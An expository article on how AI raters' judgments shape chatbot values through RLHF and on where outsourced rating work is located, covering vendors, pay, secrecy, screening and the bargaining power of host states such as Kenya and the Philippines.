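# Where AI Raters Work: Effects on Model Values and on the Bargaining Power of Host States

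## How raters' choices train a model, and how raters are hired

AI raters are people paid to judge, write or label text so that companies can train and test AI models. The companies that develop the models, called labs, outsource much of this work, and many raters live in lower-wage countries such as Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela. Raters' judgments influence chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Raters may therefore bring the values of the societies they live in into a product that people use worldwide. The labs' need for their work may also give the countries where they live, called host states, some influence over the labs.

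### From a rater's choice to a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Continuing text is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025) illustrates the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gave the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

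That further training usually starts with imitation. Raters write good answers to sample prompts, and the lab trains the base model to reproduce them. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts and ranked model answers to another 33,000. A last set of 31,000 prompts, used for reinforcement learning, had no human labels.

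The comparison comes after the imitation stage. In an example from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer briskly recommends practice and sleep and tells the user to stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through followed by rest. A rater reads both and marks the better one, often on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Labs commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be wrong, because the rater only judged it better than the other. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

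No lab could ask a person about every answer that a model produces during training, so it trains another model to predict what raters would choose. This reward model is usually a copy of the chatbot in progress with a new final layer, which returns a single number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical formula for contests between pairs, links those numbers to the raters' choices:

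$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The reward r(x, A) is the number the reward model gives answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 percent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the other's, and the adjustment is largest when the reward model had ranked the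 pair in the wrong order.

The formula does not record who made each choice. Suppose raters in one country supply three-quarters of the judgments on a pair of answers and always pick A, while raters in another country supply the rest and always pick B. The best fit is a 75 percent chance that a rater picks A, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1. Later training will then favor A for users everywhere. The fit would be the same if the split came from random error by individuals instead of a consistent disagreement between the two countries.

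In the last stage the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward whatever scored well. Left alone, this process drifts toward odd text that happens to earn high scores, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that raters saw. Labs therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the chatbot's answer probabilities and those of the model it started from. The ideal result of this trade-off has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows, with small changes of notation:

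$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

π(y | x) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. The starting model is usually the base model after the imitation stage, though some papers use the base model itself. The exponential function exp turns the reward into a multiplier, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives the brisk answer 90 percent of the time and the warm answer 10 percent, and the reward model scores the warm answer 2 points higher. The warm answer's share then rises to 45 percent with β at 1, 86 percent with β at 0.5, and 23 percent with β at 2. An answer that the starting model would never give still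 has a probability of zero, however much raters might have liked it.

Raters are one of several sources of a chatbot's values, and the base model can influence even the reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on two families of base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest. A Llama-based one, from the same developer and trained on the same preference data, favored "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. Two chatbots may therefore differ in their values even if the same raters made the same choices for both.

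Direct preference optimization is a variant without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, expressing it in terms of the ratio between the trained and starting models' probabilities, plus a term containing Z(x). Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel. A lab can then train the chatbot directly on the pairs by raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so the raters' choices matter just as much as they do with a reward model.

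By late 2026, RLHF was one of several training stages, as Lambert describes. Labs also train models on problems with checkable answers, and AI judges supply some of the feedback that people once gave.

Whether a rater's location should matter depends on what a lab wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case a rater in Manila who disagrees with a designer in San Francisco has made a mistake. They may supply evidence, such as what a community finds offensive, and then their local knowledge is the reason to hire them. Or they may hold authority to decide how the system should behave, which on Coyne's account requires a random or representative sample of the public. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim to have such a sample. They wrote that InstructGPT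 followed "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

They tested how far those preferences carried over to other raters. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters whose choices were in the training data. The drop is small, but all the raters were hired through the same two companies and passed the same screening test, so the experiment cannot show how people hired elsewhere would have chosen.

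### Five kinds of work

Popular accounts of the people behind AI often merge jobs that have little in common technically. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) point out in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* that the well-known label "ghost work" covers social media moderation and customer chat as well as the preparation of AI data. Workers' own statements can combine jobs too. In May 2024, 97 data labelers, content moderators and AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, they described labeling images and text for tools such as ChatGPT, and viewing murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day. The letter is evidence about working conditions, but it doesn't show how many of the signatories ever chose between two chatbot answers.

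| Kind of work | What the person does | What the result is for | Does it feed a reward model directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers | Compares two or more model answers to a prompt | Training the reward model | Yes |
| Writing model answers | Writes a good answer for the model to imitate | Training the starting model | No |
| Labeling toxic text | Marks passages as violent, sexual or hateful | Training a filter | No |
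| Red-teaming | Tries to make a model produce harmful output | Finding faults to correct | Only if raters then compare the answers |
| Moderating social media | Removes posts that break a platform's rules | Running the platform | No |

In the second formula, rankings determine the reward r, while written answers shape the starting model π₀. A rater who writes answers can therefore affect a chatbot's tone and opinions without ranking anything. Written answers also indirectly affect the reward, since labs usually build the reward model from the same starting model.

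Labs use toxicity labels outside the formula, to train a separate classifier that removes passages from training text or blocks a chatbot's output. The labelers' sense of what is offensive may then affect what users see through what the classifier removes or blocks.

Red-teaming produces prompts that elicit bad answers, but these prompts affect the reward only once someone judges the answers. Social media moderation usually has no link to a chatbot, and Muldoon and colleagues exclude moderators from their definition of AI data work when the moderators' decisions are not used to produce AI. Much outsourced data work involves no language. For example, Muldoon and colleagues did their 2023 fieldwork in Kenya and Uganda at a firm that specialized in labeling images for uses such as self-driving cars. Such evidence is useful for studying employers and wages in a host state, but much less so for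 studying a chatbot's values.

### From lab to rater

Labs usually get raters through at least one vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters for them. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a report for the Dutch research center SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 such firms working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Lambert describes a typical purchase of preference data, in which the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A contract of this size is considered small and costs about half a million dollars. The buyer expects to discard more of the data from the early batches than from the later ones.

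The vendor may employ the raters or subcontract the work. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes a short chain in which Meta contracted with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that employed workers in its Nairobi offices. One worker said that Sama's software recorded attendance and Meta's recorded productivity and bathroom breaks. Other chains run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

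Raters at the far end of the hiring chain often do not know whom they work for. Privacy International cites Kenyan raters on the platform Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned it. AFP (2025), the French news agency, found that non-disclosure agreements, common in the industry, keep many workers from speaking out. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, traces low pay and other problems to this structure, in which companies take the economic value in one place while legal responsibility for working conditions lies in another.

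Vendors organize the work in two main ways. Business process outsourcing firms (BPOs) employ raters and usually seat them in an office. Labor platforms give tasks online to self-employed people, typically paying per task. Muldoon and colleagues explain that an outsourcing firm costs a lab more but offers trained staff, supervision, better data security and the chance to send poor work back. A platform provides a large workforce quickly and cheaply, but the lab has less control over quality. Platform raters generally have no employment contract, and Silva notes that their payment can depend on the client's approval of the result. The legal line between the two arrangements is in dispute. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025) describes a class action that accuses the vendor Surge AI of wrongly treating its annotators as independent contractors.

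The form of hiring also affects what a government can do. When an outsourcing firm has an office in the country, there is a local employer of record that labor inspectors can visit and workers can sue. A platform needs little more than raters with internet connections, and it can stop offering tasks in a country from one day to the next. Privacy International describes a Kenyan annotator whose tasks dried up as work moved to countries such as Nepal and the Philippines.

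Each party's bargaining power depends largely on its outside options, meaning what it can do if no deal is reached. A lab that can get nearly the same data from another vendor loses little by walking away, while a vendor with one main client may lose much of its business. Silva found single clients that accounted for between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, whereas the large technology companies kept several vendors at once. When Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen in 2024, Appen lost a client worth roughly 30 percent of its revenue, and Google said it would move the work to new suppliers. Vendors sometimes have the advantage, however. Lambert describes good vendors as short of qualified people and able to favor their biggest customers, which leaves smaller labs waiting. Similarly, the power of a host state that wants higher wages or safer work depends on what a lab would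 lose by moving the work to another country, compared with what the state would lose in jobs and investment. A state whose raters have a scarce skill or language can demand more than one whose raters a vendor could replace within weeks.

These arrangements raise two questions. The first is whether raters' location still affects a model's values after a lab has written the instructions, screened the raters and pooled their choices in a single reward. The second is whether hosting raters gives a state any power over labs that can buy the work elsewhere.

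## Where the work is done: company disclosures, contracts and worker counts

Both questions depend on knowing where raters work, which public records only partly show. Labs have sometimes surveyed their own raters, journalists have obtained contracts, and researchers have counted vendors. Much of this evidence is about image labeling or content moderation rather than ranking answers.

### What labs have published about their raters

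The best-known figures come from Ouyang and colleagues' voluntary, anonymous survey of the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Nineteen replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe each accounted for 5 percent. These percentages fit 18 people (four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries), so one respondent probably skipped the question.

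This is good evidence that people from lower-wage countries ranked answers for the forerunner of ChatGPT, but weak evidence of how much of the work they did. About half of the contractors did not reply, and one more Filipino would have raised the Filipino share from 22 to 26 percent. Nationality also doesn't establish residence, since a Filipino contractor could have lived in California. An earlier OpenAI survey, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found a different mix, with 45 percent American and 30 percent Filipino.

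Worker counts can also mislead because some raters do far more work than others. For *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with a web browser, OpenAI used 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from the vendor Surge AI. The five most active contractors produced about half of the data. If the work on InstructGPT was as uneven, the nationalities of a few people mattered more than the overall mix in the survey table.

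Anthropic's early preference data came mainly from the United States. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core group of about 30 raters. Roughly half came from Upwork, and the rest were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a labor platform for small online tasks. The MTurk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's weekly comparisons.

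The 324 red-teamers for Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) were also in the United States, 307 of them from MTurk and 17 from Upwork. A minority of them produced most of the attacks, and only 115 answered a demographic survey. In *STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming study, participants spent 3,236 hours attacking a model and judging the results. All of them lived in the United States, for what the researchers called logistical reasons.

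Labs' recent documents contain less. Anthropic's 2026 system card, the technical report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has one short paragraph on crowd workers. Anthropic reaches them through data work platforms, and they do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The paragraph confirms that people were still choosing between model answers for Anthropic in 2026, but it names no platform or country and gives no headcount.

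For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, outside researchers Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. In one question, they asked the companies directly how their data workers were paid and protected, and where they lived. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies. Training data was among the most opaque subjects in 2025.

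Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two best-known labs, earned the point. According to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Anthropic gets data from internal teams and various outside vendors and regards further details as proprietary. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's vendors, its instructions to them, and the pay and location of their workers as "Not disclosed." Even a full answer could have left out a country with a fifth of a source's workers, because companies had to name only countries with at least a quarter of them.

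Some vendors' names are public anyway. Surge AI names Anthropic as a client on its website. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used* summarizes a Business Insider story about leaked Surge documents, which described work to make Anthropic's AI sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents accurately. Anthropic said it had not known about the document at the center of the story, a list of websites for raters. The leak is strong evidence of what the raters did and for whom, but it doesn't show where they lived.

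### Counting the vendors

The widest survey of vendors is Silva's study for SOMO. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) described it as newly released in April 2026. Silva used media reports, trade union statements and company publications to identify the firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to have 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The total of 30 suppliers is a minimum, because the study would miss any that no public source mentions. The study did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

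The same report also gives a figure of almost 500 companies, taken from the business database Crunchbase. That figure includes firms that do any kind of AI data collection or labeling, so it is a better guide to the size of the industry than to the number of companies that could sell preference data to a lab. The figure of 30 suppliers may also overstate that number, because some of them may handle only images.

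The list also shows where companies are based, not where their workers are. Of the 30 suppliers, 20 have their headquarters in the United States, and nearly all the others are in wealthy countries. Silva notes that much of the work is done in countries with lower wages and weaker labor protections.

Business relationships can also change quickly, so a list of a company's suppliers may be out of date within months. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI, a large vendor that also worked for Meta's rivals. Google soon said it would end its contracts with Scale, reportedly worth $150 million a year, or about a fifth of Scale's revenue, and other clients followed. A month later Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

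### Kenya: OpenAI's contract with Sama

The public record of OpenAI's agreement with Sama in Nairobi is unusually detailed. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, Time magazine, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers.

OpenAI wanted labels to train a classifier that would filter violent, sexual and hateful text from ChatGPT's output and from later models' training data. From November 2021, the company sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many with graphic descriptions of abuse, torture or suicide. About three dozen workers labeled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70.

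The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, at $12.50 per hour of work. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Most were junior labelers, who had a basic salary of about $170 a month and a monthly bonus of about $70 for the explicit material. Sama disputed the hourly figures. It gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors. In a statement quoted by BigDATAwire, Sama said it paid $210 to $323 a month. The junior labelers' combined salary and bonus of about $240 falls within that range, so the two sides disagreed less about monthly pay than about how to present it.

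The relationship ended soon after Sama began a separate pilot project in February 2022 to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said that there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted such images, and that it had not opened them.

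Sama then canceled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labeling, and delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early. The four workers said managers had given them another reason. On February 14, Time had published an investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior staff the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Most of the labelers moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs.

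OpenAI later said the contracts were worth about $150,000. At the agreed rate, that would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 37 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 workers. The vendor, Sama, withdrew from the contracts, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November.

OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers contributed to a filter that became part of ChatGPT. Perrigo's documents include one case in which a labeler's own judgment could have mattered. She was unsure whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence and asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document records no reply.

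In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all language and moderation work by March and focus on labeling images and video. Evidence about Sama's staff from after March 2023 is therefore more likely to concern images than text.

### Other work in Kenya

Kenya's Data Labelers Association had about 800 members in October 2025, according to AFP. This is the best recent figure for organized data workers in the country, but it is not a count of raters. The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, has labeled images since 2018 and described tracing the wounds of dead people on screen. Its secretary general no longer works for AI companies. In 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, he recalls being the human who wrote the messages for AI sex bots. That work fits none of the five kinds described earlier, unless a company later trains a model on the conversations.

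Chinese companies also hire in Kenya. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), an investigation for the news outlet Rest of World, describes a man in Nairobi watching short clips of waves and yoga poses over and over at three in the morning to decide whether each is in slow motion. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports that the companies recruit through WhatsApp, often among students, and offer no contracts. Shifts last up to 12 hours and can pay as little as $5.42.

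This work is video labeling, so it does not show that Kenyans influence the values of Chinese chatbots. It is more relevant to Kenya's bargaining power. Additional buyers give workers better alternatives if American companies leave, but recruiting workers over WhatsApp without a contract leaves the Kenyan government with no obvious employer to inspect or tax.

### The Philippines, India and Venezuela

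The strongest evidence of preference work by Filipinos is still OpenAI's two surveys from 2020 and 2022. More recent evidence from the Philippines concerns other tasks. Silva cites a 2025 report by the news site Equal Times on Scale AI workers there who labeled data for Google's self-driving car division.

The evidence on India has a similar gap. Ouyang and colleagues had one Indian respondent, and Perrigo notes that Sama employed people in India to label data for Silicon Valley clients. Dias found a project open to workers in India, the Philippines, the United States and three Latin American countries, but it required them to photograph and film their own identity documents and did not involve judging text.

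For *From Double to Triple Burden* (2025), Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025. They named Appen, Telus International and Scale AI's platforms Remotasks and Outlier among their sources of work. Mushro found them through online communities and personal referrals, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many people do this work, and Mushro reports that the region has few or no statistics on it. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, which is itself a vendor, and draws partly on Sapien's data. Mushro lists Venezuela, Colombia, Nigeria, Vietnam, India and the Philippines as the main centers of online data work. The list omits Kenya, which features heavily in journalism about AI labor.

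| Country | Vendors or platforms | Best available figure | Kind of work documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Sama; informal recruiters for Chinese firms | About 800 association members, October 2025 (AFP) | Toxicity labels, moderation, image and video labeling |
| Philippines | Scale AI | 22 percent of 2022 survey answers, about four people (Ouyang and colleagues) | Ranking and writing answers; labeling data for self-driving cars |
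| India | Sama | 5 percent of the same answers, about one person (Ouyang and colleagues) | Ranking and writing answers; general data labeling |
| Venezuela | Remotasks, Outlier, Appen, Telus International | Part of a four-country sample of 30, 2025 (Mushro) | Data annotation, with no separate figure for preference data |

None of these figures measures a national workforce, so they should not be used to rank the countries. Perrigo's documents show Kenyans labeling text for ChatGPT's filter, while the OpenAI surveys show Filipinos and Bangladeshis working at the stage where raters' choices set the reward. Bangladesh receives far less attention than Kenya in debates about who trains chatbots, but it had as many respondents in the 2022 survey as the Philippines.

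### Specialists and raters in richer countries

Labs also buy judgments that require professional training. *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project, known internally as Marlin, in which about 1,000 software engineers gave feedback on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is more people working on a single product than belong to Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Their feedback was meant to bring the tool's answers closer to what a professional developer would produce. They worked through Snorkel AI, a vendor that hires contractors in specialist subjects. The article describes contractors around the world, so expert raters do not necessarily live in the United States.

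Other raters work in rich countries but are not highly paid specialists. Silva mentions American workers at the vendor GlobalLogic who improved Google's Gemini models, and American raters at Appen who won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour while working on an earlier version of Google's chatbot. In Dublin, workers at the vendor Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) cites such jobs to argue that the industry is lowering labor standards in rich and poor countries alike. The union has an interest in organizing these workers, but the cases support its narrower point that low-wage AI work also exists in rich countries.

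It is harder to show that rating has moved to the United States, because Americans were already the largest group in OpenAI's 2020 survey and supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons in 2022. The change in qualifications is clearer. Mushro reports that developers now want less data of higher quality and that platforms reserve their best-paid tasks for workers with credentials or company connections. A host state that mainly offers low wages could therefore lose work even if labs continue to hire abroad.

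### Why the map is unreliable

Many workers are missing from the record because their projects are secret. Dias, who spent a year mapping labor platforms, found that they commonly advertise projects under nicknames without naming the client. One project on Telus's platform, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 for videos that imitated security camera footage. A worker on such a project can describe the task and the pay but cannot link either to a particular model. Appen's terms also forbid workers from discussing confidential work in outside groups, where Dias found many of her sources.

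Some outsourcing firms' contracts also limit what they can say about their clients, according to a Rest of World investigation summarized in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals big tech’s secretive outsourcing practices exploiting African workers* (2025). Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), based on interviews with more than 200 delivery riders and data workers on several continents, calls for a ban on non-disclosure agreements that silence complaints of abuse. More information becomes public where workers have organized or gone to court despite such agreements, as in Nairobi, so the map of where raters work may partly reflect where people have been able to speak.

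Subcontracting hides raters' locations even from people who can read the contracts. A lab that buys from an American vendor may list only that vendor in its accounts, even if the vendor uses a subsidiary in Manila or freelancers in Caracas. Each firm in the chain may know only the next one, so a lab could accurately report where its vendors are based without knowing where its raters live.

Raters can also appear to be in a country where they are not. Platforms usually infer location from account details and the connection's internet address. Someone in Nairobi could rent a verified account from a person in Ohio and connect through a virtual private network, which replaces the user's address with one elsewhere, and the platform would record an American rater. Raters have a clear motive to do this, because identical tasks often pay differently by country. Dias found that the identity-document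 project paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. Mushro reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America.

It is hard to measure how many raters disguise their location, because a successful disguise leaves an ordinary-looking account. But people have more reason to pretend to be in a high-wage country than in a low-wage one, so platform records probably overstate the share of raters in places such as the United States. The same uncertainty applies to early figures like Anthropic's, which presumably depend on where MTurk accounts were registered.

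Raters' own answers are not fully reliable. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that nearly half of the MTurk workers surveyed admitted lying on demographic questions. OpenAI's nationality surveys may be more trustworthy, because they were anonymous and the 2020 researchers told raters that their answers would not affect their jobs. But a rater who had used a false location to get the work would still have had some reason to lie.

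Even a correct location may not show where a judgment came from. Dias found Brazilians who had to check 40 posts and advertisements an hour for Meta through Appen. Pressed for time and without adequate guidelines, some asked ChatGPT to classify the material. The records would correctly place those workers in Brazil, although the classifications came from a San Francisco company's chatbot.

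## How instructions and screening decide which judgments count

A judgment by a rater in Manila or Nairobi affects a chatbot only if the lab accepts it. Labs and vendors choose whom to recruit, test the applicants, write the instructions and check the work. At each step they can substitute their own preferences for a rater's. InstructGPT's pipeline, from 2022, is still the best documented.

### Recruitment and entry tests

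According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), labs first look for raters with a good education and excellent English. These requirements limit how well raters can represent their countries. Three-quarters of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35, and people who write fluent English and find work online may also differ from most of their compatriots in other ways.

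Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. At least 96 percent of the data was in English, so raters in several countries spent nearly all their time judging English answers to English prompts. The researchers generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, although some raters used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages.

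The OpenAI researchers tested how often candidates' judgments matched their own. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. For legal reasons OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so the researchers asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech about. The researchers then used all four results to make a subjective final selection.

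Ouyang and colleagues could reject a candidate whose rankings differed too much from their own before the candidate produced any training data. They acknowledged their own influence: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

Even after the tests, screened raters often disagreed. They agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, where random choices between two answers would give 50 percent. A separate group from the same vendors, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed more often, 77.3 percent of the time. This group also preferred InstructGPT to its base model, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the screened raters, so screening seems to have had little effect on judgments of overall quality. The comparison is less informative about values, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and people with very different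 values can agree that this is a fault.

### Instructions, corrections and removal

Raters who pass the tests receive written rules and sometimes examples. In a 2019 OpenAI project that Coyne cites, the researchers supplied about 100 comparisons of their own to show raters what they wanted.

Instructions can reverse which answer a rater should choose. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something dangerous, a rater following the training instructions would favor the helpful answer, even if she would have refused the request herself. Under the evaluation instructions, she would usually favor the refusal.

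Instructions to raters can also affect the finished model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this explanation by training a second model without the instruction.

Instructions never cover everything, so OpenAI's researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and revised the rules when raters found them confusing. As a result, OpenAI could end up deciding the cases that raters were unsure about.

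Labs and vendors can also remove raters after they start. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two standard checks, which measure how often raters agree with each other and how often they agree with experts. Labs use the second check to keep only the raters who closely match the experts. Raters can also lose their work for using AI to do it, a ban that protects their own judgment in a way that a check on agreement does not. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the thousands of contractors OpenAI had in 2026 lost their work for this reason.

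### How removing a group can reverse the reward

A small calculation shows what is at stake in an agreement check. Suppose that group A makes up 70 percent of raters and picks answer X over answer Y 40 percent of the time. Group B makes up the other 30 percent and picks X 90 percent of the time. The groups might come from two countries. If the lab keeps everyone, X wins this share of the choices:

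$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.55$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that X wins. With group B included, X wins 55 percent of the choices, so its lead is ln(0.55/0.45), or +0.20. If an agreement check removes group B, X wins only 40 percent and its lead becomes ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41. The reward model then gives Y the higher reward, although no rater's choices have changed.

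Reinforcement learning can widen the difference. Suppose the starting model gives X and Y equally often, and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1. The ideal trained chatbot then gives X 88 percent of the time if the data include both groups' choices, but 2 percent of the time if group B's choices are left out.

Whether group B passes screening depends on whose answers the lab uses as the standard. In a hypothetical entry test, one item in five resembles this pair, and both groups match the researchers on 85 percent of the other items, whether the researchers prefer X or Y. If the researchers prefer Y, group A scores 80 percent on average and group B scores 70 percent, so a cutoff of 75 percent excludes the typical member of group B. If they prefer X, the averages are 76 and 86 percent, and the typical member of either group passes.

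When raters are compared with each other, a member of group A agrees with a randomly chosen rater on this pair 49 percent of the time, and a member of group B 54 percent of the time. Group B agrees more often despite being smaller because its strong preference makes X the more common choice overall. Minorities do not always do worse on agreement checks, but they are vulnerable when the lab grades them against its own staff.

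The training data would not show the exclusion, because people who fail an entry test contribute no judgments. Disagreement among those who pass can also be hard to see. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater judge most of their comparisons.

Screening can change results in real data too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two existing human feedback datasets. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters for contradicting themselves is easier to justify than removing them for disagreeing with a lab's researchers, yet it still changed many verdicts. The figures don't show that screening excludes more people from one country than from another.

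### Guidelines from OpenAI and Surge AI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the principles that the company trains its models to follow. The aims it lists include preventing serious harm to users and others, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI warns that the public version may omit details and that its released models do not yet follow it fully. The document describes how models should behave, so a rater's handbook might differ. Still, few raters would consider OpenAI's legal position unprompted, and a rater in Manila may see nothing wrong with an answer that could lead to a lawsuit in California.

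Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, uses leaked documents to describe a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Contractors summarize what each user seems to want, then rate and critique several possible answers. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as if it were human.

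OpenAI set the instructions in its guide before any contractor saw a prompt. A rater who considers generous praise good manners must still mark down an answer that flatters the user. The guide gives raters more discretion on warmth, because it uses the word "appropriately" without specifying how much warmth is appropriate. They have less discretion on safety, since they must escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's past conversations, which can mention where the user lives. A contractor could then try to judge an answer by the user's local standards instead of her own.

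Vendors also write rules. Futurism describes leaked safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover subjects including medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence.

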